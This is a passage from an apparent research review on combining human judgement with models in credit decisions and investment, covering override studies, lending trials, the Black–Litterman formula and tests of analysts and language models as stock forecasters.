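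Two other microlending experiments on Lu's page, both still under review, tried to change evaluators' attitudes instead of the information on the screen. In one, evaluators read a message presenting them as the main authority over the decision. They processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, but the summary reports only that their decisions got no worse, so a bank cannot treat a stronger sense of responsibility as proof of better decisions. In the other, researchers guided evaluators to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances, and accuracy improved.

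### Following the advice

Customers make the final decision about their investments, so good advice helps them only if they follow it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The trial first measured the quality of the advice and then customers' willingness to follow it.

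The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million loans listed on a lending platform up to the end of 2018. It used seven facts about each loan and had an AUC of 0.71 on loans it had not seen. In September 2021, 27 bankers each judged ten loans from the same seven facts, then saw the AI's risk rating and judged the loans again. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the advice, but the trial included too few bankers to rule out moderate harm. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

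That October and November, research assistants approached customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, a customer could invest €100 provided by the researchers or keep it. She decided once alone and once after receiving advice, knowing that at least a tenth of participants would have one decision paid out. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 got the AI's advice and 42 got the advice of a banker who had worked with the AI. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group, but the researchers presented it as the banker's alone.

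Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with AI than when it came from the AI alone. The difference was largest for the riskier loans. It also held on the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, which 79% of decisions matched when it came from the banker with AI and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Hiding the AI's involvement made no significant difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker's presence rather than to the idea of two advisers combining their strengths.

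Both sources were right on seven of the ten loans. The banker's involvement therefore made the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. Whether that helps customers depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose it is right with probability q, and the share of decisions that follow it rises by d, spread evenly over good and bad advice. Because there are only two choices, the share of correct decisions changes by

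d × (2q − 1)

When d is 15.5 percentage points and the advice is right 70% of the time, customers make correct decisions 6.2 points more often. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, they make correct decisions 3.1 points less often.

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with the banker involved. The actual gain was probably smaller than that suggests, because the estimate is based on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives enormous weight to avoiding a total loss. If a defaulted loan paid nothing, avoiding a loss in about one decision in 12 would be enough to produce the 45% estimate, and would be worth about €8 for every €100 at stake.

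The researchers repeated the test online in 2024 with 87 usable participants, giving both groups identical advice and telling both that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who believed a banker was involved still followed it about 7 points more often. Participants expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so a belief that bankers were better forecasters doesn't explain the difference. People who were unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker, and this trust was associated with following the advice.

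The preference for a human may not be universal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no difference between a human and an automated adviser in investment behaviour, and almost none in trust. It suggests that people might still favour a human when investing their own savings, but Yang and colleagues' customers weren't using their savings either. The German trial implies that adding a banker's name could increase a bank's sales of bad advice as well as good. Customers who learn that a banker "worked with" the AI still don't know whether she changed anything.

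### Language models in the trials

The models in these four trials assess loans, but applicants' use of large language models can also affect what a human reviewer sees. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises a randomised field experiment in which 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 small-loan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model from 0% to 75%.

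When 15% to 30% of applicants used a language model, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and the default rate did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications began to sound alike. Evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, yet the loans they approved performed worse. The study is under review and won a conference award in 2025, so its language models are from that year or earlier. Better models might not solve the problem, because it comes from the applications' similarity rather than bad writing.

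Language models can make some soft information less useful to loan officers. If a bakery owner has a model write her plan for a second shop, the officer learns less about her competence from how polished it is. It is harder to fake what the officer sees when visiting the shop.

Research on language models as advisers also goes out of date quickly. *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, a pension-portfolio experiment published in August 2026, compares advice from several versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Its participants' willingness to follow that advice may be a poor guide to how savers would respond to a current system.

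### Why the results differ

The trials gave people different opportunities to improve on a model, and then judged them by different results.

| Trial | What was compared | What the person could add | Main results measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriter or automated system | Probably little beyond a closer reading of the application | Profit and default per loan |
| Costello and colleagues | More or less freedom to depart from a model | Knowledge from dealing with the customer | Late payment, credit scores and orders |
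| *The Power of Disagreement* | Evaluator, algorithm or both | Spotting contradictions, especially with a rich file | Correct approvals and refusals |
| Yang and colleagues | AI advice, with or without a banker | A second reading of the same seven facts | Accuracy of advice and how often customers followed it |

The findings seem to conflict most over difficult borrowers. The car lender's underwriters did worst on the borrowers whose defaults were hardest to predict, while the trade suppliers did best with the customers the public knew least about. But a borrower can be hard to judge for two reasons. Sometimes the available facts predict very little, and a person who studies them longer mostly adds inconsistency. Other times, only someone who deals with the borrower has the useful facts. The flour mill knows that the bakery's weekly order has halved, whereas an underwriter reading a dealer's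 application probably never meets the buyer.

The table also shows that reviewers can sometimes improve on a model without soft information. Yang and colleagues' bankers had no private facts and, as one would expect, did not improve the advice. The evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did improve on their algorithm, apparently because its stated reasons exposed some of its errors. A more consistent model would leave fewer visible signs of its mistakes for reviewers to catch.

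The information a model captures also changes over time. Before 2017, Credit2B calculated its score from a short list of hand-picked factors. Suppliers probably had information that this score missed about many customers whom the later neural network could assess without their help. If a newer model could use suppliers' notes and emails, people would probably improve its assessments of even fewer customers. The 2018 results are better evidence that private information matters than of how many borrowers it matters for today.

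The same behaviour can count as a success or a failure depending on which outcome is measured. Suppliers who gave more credit to contested customers did badly on late payment but, if the order figures are right, well on sales. The car lender's underwriters may have made a similar trade-off by charging less, but profit per loan would not capture any extra business they won. The German bankers did not measurably improve accuracy, but they made customers more likely to act. A bank has to decide which of these results it wants before it can judge whether its reviewers are worth their salaries.

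Pay is the hardest explanation to test, because none of the four trials varied it alongside the model. The German bankers earned money for accuracy, while the car lender's underwriters behaved as if winning loans mattered most. Cole and colleagues' experiment with Indian loan officers showed that pay can change how carefully people examine a file. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses one small-business lender's records to link officers' contribution to how their employer evaluates them. The car lender's underwriters might therefore have done better under a different bonus scheme, and the trade suppliers might have done worse if they had paid their credit staff for sales.

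## What lenders' records show about overrides

Lenders' records can cover thousands of overrides by people doing their normal jobs. But borrowers don't receive overrides at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

### A lender that brought people back

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has decided loans in three ways. Credit officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI system then decided every application by itself until mid-2023, when the company put people back in the loop. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the system could no longer fully offset high risk with a high rate. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach customers for whom soft information probably mattered more.

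The current system uses boosted trees and more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

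Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more than the AI recommended, at a lower rate and for longer.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

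The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit per loan than the AI's decisions were estimated to earn. The gain averaged only 0.2% of the money borrowers drew, and it varied widely. The officers reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

About 61% of these loans were low-side overrides, meaning that officers approved them although the AI had refused them. The Zhejiang lender's officers seem to have treated a refusal as only a suggestion. The loans they approved against the AI's advice earned less than those that both approved. In the microlending experiment that ASU News described, by contrast, the gains came from a few corrections.

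### Estimating the AI's profit

The AI's profit is hypothetical because the company lent on the officers' terms. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionately less and been just as likely to default. If the AI would have refused the loan, they assume the company lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate on the previous month's loans, but they still use the original borrower's repayment record.

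Chen and colleagues' worked example shows how much depends on these assumptions. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 yuan under the AI's limit, for a profit of 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with the extra 2,442 yuan.

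But the AI's limit would have covered everything the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn the same 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,049 yuan.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more. That is plausible, but officers may also give higher limits to people who want to borrow more. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount, up to the AI's limit, their results for soft information, incentives and bias became much weaker.

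The assumption about defaults may be more serious. In a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Miao Liu of Boston College points out that a larger loan can itself cause a default. If an officer doubles a bakery's loan and the bakery then can't meet the payments, the method assumes it would also have defaulted on the smaller loan. The method therefore understates the cost of the officer's mistake. Liu suggests letting the probability of default change with the terms of the loan, or dropping the hypothetical profit and studying late payments directly.

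The company also recovers the principal on nearly all its loans. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender's debt collectors may pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates. A bank that loses half the money when a borrower defaults might not profit from lending as generously, so the small average gain is weak evidence that officers improve on a good model.

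### When officers added or lost money

Differences between loans are more informative than the average, as long as the errors in the estimated profit are unrelated to the factors being compared. The table shows, in percentage points of the amount drawn, how much more or less officers contributed in each situation than on other loans.

| Situation | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
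| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
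| Employee who prepared the application worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

One officer's written comment gives an example of the soft information. It noted that a borrower's debts had grown mainly because of a home renovation, which was now finished. This resembles Meehl's broken leg example, because the AI's data included the debt but probably not the fact that the renovation was over.

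The company's management may have contributed to some of the losses. It displayed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind added less value. Officers were also supposed to visit the employees who prepared applications, to make sure they did not misrepresent borrowers. These visits took longer in remote provinces, so officers may have made fewer there.

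Chen and colleagues treat the results for borrowers with other loans and for repeated document requests as signs of algorithm aversion. This interpretation is less convincing, since an officer who asks for a bank statement may just be checking it. The result for document requests was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all 12 factors together. Even combined with the month, the industry and the officer, each factor explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a bank could not use this table to identify worthwhile overrides.

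In July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on loan quality, measured by default rates. Chen and colleagues compare the half-years before and after the change. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points. But the loss when officers were behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and the loss during the busiest hours grew from almost nothing to 0.60 points.

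These changes fit the theory that pay affects how officers use soft information. But every officer moved to the new policy at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company also separated loan approval from the department that finds customers, and the officers had gained six months' experience with the AI.

### Two kinds of information in one decision

A loan officer can be bad at interpreting figures but good at finding new facts. Miao Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020) separated these two skills using records from a large Chinese lender to small businesses. The lender's officers saw each borrower's recorded information, could phone for more, and then decided how much to lend.

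Liu trained one model to predict repayment from the recorded information, and used it to give larger loans to borrowers who looked more likely to repay. On loans he had set aside for testing, this raised the lender's estimated profit by at least 38%. He chose these loans at random rather than from a later period, so the test does not show how well the model would work if conditions changed.

He also trained a separate model to imitate each officer's use of the recorded information. In the repayment model, 147 variables were useful, but the officers used only 25 to 56. The officers also combined variables mostly linearly, so each one added or subtracted about the same amount regardless of the others, while the repayment model included more complicated patterns.

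Liu found that officers overreacted to striking bad figures, such as a very large negative number in the accounts, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had such a figure, compared with 15.8% of those who did not default. If 10% of all borrowers default, those with such a figure have a default risk of about 16.5%, which is higher than average, but most would still repay.

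The same figures had a useful effect, because officers gathered more soft information after seeing them. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the imitation model could not explain. That part could also include moods or mistakes, but it strongly predicted how loans turned out, so at least some of it was knowledge. Degryse and colleagues also reported evidence in 2011 that soft information made banks' screening more accurate.

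Liu then trained a model on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The new model gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany useful soft information, and it made better decisions than either the officers or the original model. The method still requires skilled officers, because the model is trained on their loans.

### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

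Some interventions never appear in a list of overrides. Suppose a model gives a café a probability of default of 8.3%, just above the 8% cut-off. The officer raises the estimate of next year's sales, runs the model again and gets 7.9%. The bank's records show an ordinary approval, although changing the estimate had the same effect as a low-side override.

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl examine officers who re-enter data until a loan passes. A bank that forbids overrides may therefore still have human discretion in its lending, but in a less visible form. Re-entering data isn't always manipulation, because the first figure may have been a typing error.

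If a bank saves every run of the model, including the inputs that changed, it can check whether people are changing inputs to get loans approved. It can compare loans that passed on the first run with loans that passed on the third and had the same final probability of default (PD). If the second group defaults more often, the changes probably made borrowers look safer than they were. An unusually large number of loans with PDs just below the cut-off is another warning sign.

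### Testing low-side overrides

A bank that records its overrides can compare the model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a bank sets its cut-off at an 8% probability of default (PD). Loans break even at that PD if they earn $4 per $100 when the borrower repays and lose $46 when the borrower defaults. Over a year, the bank's officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would decline. The model's average PD for these applicants is 12%, which implies 24 defaults, but only 14 occur.

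The observed default rate is 7%. Its standard error, a measure of how much the rate would vary by chance, is

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 200) = 1.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 3.5% to 10.5%. The model overestimated this group's risk, since its 12% estimate is above this range. If the true average risk had been 12%, the chance of 14 or fewer defaults would have been less than 2%.

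It is less clear whether the approvals made money, because the interval includes the break-even default rate of 8%. If each loan was for $100, the bank gained $100 on $20,000 of lending (186 × $4 − 14 × $46). Two more defaults would have eliminated the profit. The bank would need about 2,500 overrides to measure a 7% default rate to within one percentage point, and a small bank might not collect that many in a decade.

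The overridden loans may also have defaulted less often than predicted because the model overestimated risk for all borrowers that year, rather than because the officers chose well. If approved borrowers with a PD of 7% defaulted only 4% of the time, the same correction would reduce the overridden group's 12% to about 7%, which is what the bank observed. The officers would then have picked applicants no safer than their corrected PDs implied. A validator therefore has to check the model's calibration on ordinary approvals before attributing the difference to the officers' judgment.

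The result does not justify a looser cut-off for everyone, because the officers hand-picked these 200 applicants. The mix of applicants also matters, because firms with good soft information may seek out banks willing to consider it.

### Why refusals can't be tested in the same way

High-side overrides leave no repayment record because the bank never makes the loans. Suppose officers refuse 1,000 applicants with an average probability of default of 5%. If 12% of them would have defaulted, the officers saved the bank $2 for every $100 it would have lent. If only 3% would have defaulted, the officers cost it $2.50. The bank's data would look the same in both cases. Some of these applicants may borrow elsewhere, but how they repay a different loan at a different rate is only a rough guide to how they would have repaid the bank.

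The Zhejiang lender's data has an even larger gap, because China's privacy law prevents the lender from keeping information about rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their results, because the lender told them that officers rarely reject applicants the AI would approve. The missing applications would then mostly be ones that both the AI and the officer rejected.

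In his discussion, Liu accepts this argument for the average but not for comparisons between loans. Officers might approve a doubtful applicant only when they have heard something especially encouraging, which would make soft information look more valuable in the comments on approved loans than it is. He suggests that Chen and colleagues report what share of AI-approved applications the officers refused. He would worry little if it was below 5%, but much more if it was 20% or 30%.

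A bank can estimate how often refused applicants would default by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it lends $10,000 each to 300 of the 1,000 applicants its officers refused, and 36 default. The default rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8.3% to 15.7%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate, so the officers were right to refuse this group on average. The sample costs the bank $60,000 in losses, but the result supports continuing to refuse such applicants, which avoids about $200,000 in losses for every 1,000.

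If only nine of the 300 default, the interval is about 1% to 5%. In that case, the officers have been turning away profitable customers, and the bank earns $75,000 from the experiment. The bank must choose the 300 refusals at random, because asking officers to pick "reasonable" ones would create a new selection problem. It also has to consider the harm to borrowers who end up with debts they can't repay. Smaller loans would limit that harm, but might not show how the borrowers would handle larger ones.

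Both Chinese lenders assign applications to officers at random, which provides a cheaper source of evidence. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 applications. The stricter officer approves 700, of which 42 default, and the more lenient officer approves 800, of which 56 default. The lenient officer's 100 extra approvals seem to have led to 14 extra defaults, a rate of 14%. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict officer approved. A difference of 14 defaults could also be due to chance, so a bank would need to compare many officers.

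This problem is much smaller in data from some euro-area central banks. These central banks rate companies to decide whether to accept bank loans to those companies as collateral, and their analysts can revise the rating a statistical model proposes. The companies generally already have their loans, so a central bank can observe defaults whether its analysts lower or raise a rating. It can then check whether the revised ratings have a higher AUC than the original ones. But a lower rating might make a bank less willing to renew a loan, which could itself cause trouble for the company.

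### Unequal treatment

Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) found that firms applying through branches far from the office with final authority received less credit than firms with the same score applying through closer branches. They attribute this to the difficulty of communicating soft information credibly over a distance, the problem Stein's theory describes. A bakery that applies through a distant branch may therefore get less credit even if its loan officer thinks as highly of the owner as an officer at a closer branch would.

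The evidence that officers favour borrowers from their own province is less certain. Officers at the Zhejiang lender contributed one percentage point less on these loans, as one would expect if they gave people from home overly generous terms. But when Chen and colleagues analysed the loans' actual profit instead, controlling for the AI's estimated profit, the effect was zero. Neither test directly shows that these borrowers got better terms than others with the same risk.

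To check whether officers treat women and men equally, for example, a bank can compare applicants with similar PDs. If officers make low-side overrides for 20% of the men just above the cut-off but only 10% of the women, the bank should investigate. It can make the same comparison for high-side overrides without repayment data, provided it has kept the refused applications. A gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the officers may have learned different things about the two groups.

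Repayment records can help a bank check whether officers hold women and men to the same standard, but average default rates can mislead. Suppose officers approve anyone whose default risk is at most 8%. The women they approve have true risks of 2% and 6%, and the men both have risks of 7%. The women will default less often on average, which could make it look as if officers held them to a stricter standard. The bank would need to compare the riskiest women and men whom officers approved, and there are usually too few of these to measure well. To find out whether officers wrongly refused more women than men, it would also need repayment data on a random sample of refused applicants from each group.

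## Expert views and models in investment and trading

Selective labels are a much smaller problem in investment than in lending, because a fund manager can look up the later price of every share she decided not to buy, while a bank never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. But skill is harder to tell from luck in investment. If a manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and her yearly results typically vary by 5 points around that average, she would need about 25 years of results to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that she was more than lucky.

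A domain expert can choose which shares an investment model covers, supply a forecast for it to use, limit the size of its positions or reject its proposed trades. Investment firms have a standard formula for using expert forecasts.

### The Black–Litterman formula

A portfolio optimiser calculates how much of each asset to hold, using the assets' expected returns and data on how their prices vary and move together. The results can be extreme. If an analyst raises one forecast by one percentage point, the optimiser may move a large part of the fund into that asset. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman of Goldman Sachs published a remedy in the early 1990s. Their method starts from the returns that market prices imply and adjusts them towards the investor's views only as far as the investor's confidence in those views justifies.

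The market-implied returns are those that would make an average investor content to hold every asset in proportion to its market value. An investor with no views of her own therefore ends up holding the market. If she has views, the blended returns μ are

μ = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + PᵀΩ⁻¹P]⁻¹ × [(τΣ)⁻¹π + PᵀΩ⁻¹q]

Here π lists the market-implied returns and q the returns in her views. P records which assets each view is about, so she can also compare two assets in a view, such as by predicting that banks will beat insurers by 2 points. Σ contains the variances and covariances of the assets' returns, and the small number τ scales them down to represent the uncertainty in π. Ω contains the variance of the error she expects in each view.

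With one asset and one view, the matrices become ordinary numbers and the formula becomes a weighted average. Suppose the market implies a return of 5% with a variance of 0.002, and the manager expects 8% with a variance of 0.004. The blended return is

(5% / 0.002 + 8% / 0.004) / (1 / 0.002 + 1 / 0.004) = 6%

The market's figure gets two-thirds of the weight because its variance is half that of the manager's view. Bates and Granger's formula for the best weighted average gives the same result when the two errors are uncorrelated. If the manager's view comes from news that other investors have already traded on, the errors are correlated and the formula counts that news twice.

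The table keeps her forecast at 8% and changes only how sure she says she is.

| Variance she states | Typical error in her view | Weight on her view | Blended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.2 points | 67% | 7.0% |
| 0.004 | 6.3 points | 33% | 6.0% |
| 0.016 | 12.6 points | 11% | 5.3% |

Lowering the variance an expert states for her forecast from 0.004 to 0.001 has the same effect as raising the forecast from 8% to 11%. Her confidence is therefore a judgement separate from the forecast, as it is when an expert supplies a prior for a probability of default (PD).

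The fund can audit her confidence if it stores every view with its date and stated variance. This takes many views, because share prices vary a lot even when the forecast is good. For a share whose yearly return has a variance of 0.04, the squared gap between her view and the outcome should average 0.044 if her stated variance of 0.004 is right, and 0.056 if her true variance is 0.016. Distinguishing the two cases takes roughly 110 independent views, so the fund can audit a team of analysts much sooner than a single manager.

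### Analysts and a machine forecaster

Stock analysts publish so many forecasts that researchers can match each one with a model's forecast for the same share at the same time. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" from five kinds of machine-learning model. It used company accounts, industry and economic data and the text of company disclosures, but no analysts' forecasts. Their January 2022 draft compares the AI analyst's forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead with 948,054 such forecasts by 11,341 human analysts, covering 6,190 firms.

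In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024, the AI was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of predictions from 2001 to 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). The AI did best when a firm had published a lot of information, while analysts did best on firms that were in financial distress, operated in fast-changing industries, or drew most of their value from research or skilled staff.

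In the draft, the researchers also tested whether the AI's lead over the analysts could be used to make money. A portfolio that bought shares when the AI was more optimistic than the analysts, and bet against them when it was less optimistic, earned a monthly alpha of 0.75% to 1.14%. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to known risks would normally earn. The researchers accounted for those risks with the Fama–French five-factor model, which covers the overall market and four company characteristics: size, price relative to book value, profitability and investment.

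The analysts may have lost because they are worse at processing information or because they are biased, since an analyst who wants to keep a company's goodwill has a reason to be optimistic. Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict the analysts' biases and remove them. In the draft, this raised the analysts' share of wins from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. The published figures imply a rise from 45.5% to 46.5%, which closes only about 22% of the gap. How much of the gap bias explains seems to depend heavily on details of the method, although the AI's overall lead does not.

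Adding the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs still improved accuracy, and the combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8% of the draft's forecasts. In the draft, an extreme error is one larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same firm over the previous three years. In the published version, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. This is some of the best evidence that expert judgement can make a financial model more robust.

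However, these analysts never saw the AI's forecast. They made their own, and a model then combined the two, much as Dawes recommended. Seeing the AI's forecast first might have made theirs less independent.

Analysts also caught up with the AI after new kinds of data became available, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. The improvement came mainly at brokers that had hired AI specialists. The AI in the comparison did not have the new data, so the result reflects the data and the staff who could process it, not just the analysts' judgement.

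In a draft paper, *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, Ye (2025) compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings up to a year ahead with those of machine-learning models in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024. The models improved faster than the analysts but had not caught up by 2024. Analysts had a larger advantage in countries with better data and more transparent institutions. Their advantage shrank after a 2018 European reform made fund managers pay separately for research, which cut analysts' pay and the number of firms they covered.

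Ye set a different task from Cao and colleagues, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Companies have some control over their reported earnings and may steer them towards what analysts expect, which makes the analysts look more accurate. Cao and colleagues chose share prices partly for this reason. Ye also used the same modelling approach in every country instead of searching for the most powerful one, so his results do not establish the limit of what machines can do.

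### Language models as analysts

Both comparisons used models built specifically to forecast numbers. General language models have since become much more capable. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026) reports that AI can pass all three levels of the institute's exam for investment professionals and can complete long analysis tasks by itself. But an exam tests knowledge that many investors have, and share prices already reflect most of that knowledge.

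Live tests are more reliable than tests on past prices, which a language model may have read about in training. In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) collected 2,845 forecasts from Google's Gemini Deep Research between May and October 2025 of whether shares in the Nasdaq 100 index would rise or fall over the next week, month or quarter. Over all three periods, the forecasts were no more accurate than chance.

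*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities supervisor, reported better results over a similar period and also tested human review. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index, then simulated buying the five with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest. In the third condition, a person checked the chatbot's answers and had it correct its errors.

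| What the chatbot received | Monthly return above the index | Shares with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| A simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions and human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The review found that one chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, to judge Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish one. Others treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although investors usually take it to mean that a share is cheap. Newer versions of the chatbots made fewer errors, but the researchers were still finding the same kinds in January 2026.

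The review's financial benefit is much less certain. It added 0.8 points a month over only ten months, while the reviewed portfolios' monthly results varied by roughly 3 to 5 points. The review also did not make the chatbots better at predicting direction across all 35 shares. Most of the improvement came from the detailed instructions, which listed 12 measures to calculate and how much weight to give each. An expert can write these once, so this test supports putting expert knowledge into the design more than it supports having a person check every answer.

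Experts' forecasts can also make a model less accurate. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 fairly small open models could forecast US companies' next-quarter earnings from their quarterly reports. When the models forecast the figure directly, 41.1% of their forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts. When they adjusted the analysts' average, 59.5% did, but the forecasts became less accurate. A reviewer who judged forecasts by their closeness to the consensus would therefore have preferred the less accurate ones. These models did not consistently beat individual analysts, but far stronger models were available by 2026.

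A language model can supply a view as well as check one. After a takeover bid, the target company's share price implies a probability that the deal will go through. If the bid is $100 a share and the shares trade at $95 but would fall to $75 without the deal, the implied probability is 80%. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports that a specialised language model beat these implied probabilities on deals it had not seen in training. According to the paper, the system is meant to support human decisions and should not trade by itself.

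Such support takes up some of the analyst's attention. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared reports that cited the data company FactSet with reports that cited other platforms, before and after FactSet added a language-model assistant to its platform in December 2023. They used 46,853 observations from January 2022 to October 2024. The FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources and 21% more analytical methods, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'.

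The decline occurred mainly among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not get worse, which suggests that the information was sound but the analysts could not process all of it. Xue and colleagues could see only which reports cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the assistant. They also note that other studies found AI tools made analysts more accurate. Still, a firm may weaken human review if it gives reviewers more AI output without more time to check it.

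### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

Fund returns reflect how a fund's people and models perform together. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared discretionary hedge funds, where people make the daily investment decisions, with systematic ones, where a computer follows rules with little or no daily intervention. They used data on more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014 and classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical".

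Some funds bet on shares, while "macro" funds bet on broad movements in interest rates, currencies and markets. The researchers adjusted returns for eight risk factors, including exposure to shares, bonds, corporate credit and market volatility. All returns in the table are yearly, after fees and above the interest on cash. The appraisal ratio divides alpha by how much the risk-adjusted returns vary, so taking bigger bets does not by itself raise it.

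| Type of fund | Return | Alpha | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.25 |

The adjustment removes most of the apparent advantage of the people who picked shares. Their funds returned 1.2 points more than the systematic ones, but mainly because they had more exposure to a rising stock market. The difference in alpha was only 0.1 points. Among macro funds, the systematic ones had an alpha 3.3 points higher, though this could be due to chance (t = 1.66, where about 2 is the usual standard). Alpha varied more within each type of fund than between types, with 5.9 to 10.5 points separating the 75th and 25th percentiles.

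Three of the four researchers had worked at Man AHL, which sells systematic funds, and the fourth advised its parent company. Even so, they argue only that investors have no good reason to avoid systematic funds. Their comparison could not show that people add nothing, because people design a systematic fund's rules and can stop it, and many discretionary managers use quantitative models. The word "quantitative" appeared only 1.7 times more often in descriptions of systematic macro funds than in those of discretionary ones.

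Simona Abis, a finance economist, studied the same divide among US stock funds open to the public. She found that quantitative funds held more stocks and concentrated on picking them, while discretionary managers switched between picking stocks and timing the market. Discretionary managers also favoured companies with less information available about them, which fits what Cao and colleagues found about analysts. Quantitative funds were more likely to crowd into the same trades.

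These fund records mostly predate modern machine learning, and the live tests used language models that newer versions have since replaced, so the size of any gap they found between people and machines is out of date. The finding that people help most where public information is scarce has held up better, because it recurs across different models, periods and types of investor.

### When trading is faster than people

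A portfolio manager has time to review a 12-month forecast, but nobody can review each order from a program that sends a thousand a second. Suppose each order is for $10,000 and a fault makes the program buy without stopping. If a trader needs 30 seconds to notice the fault and stop the program, it will have bought $300 million of shares. If she has already set a limit of $5 million, the system will stop itself after half a second. Her judgement is therefore most useful when she sets the limit, before any fault occurs.

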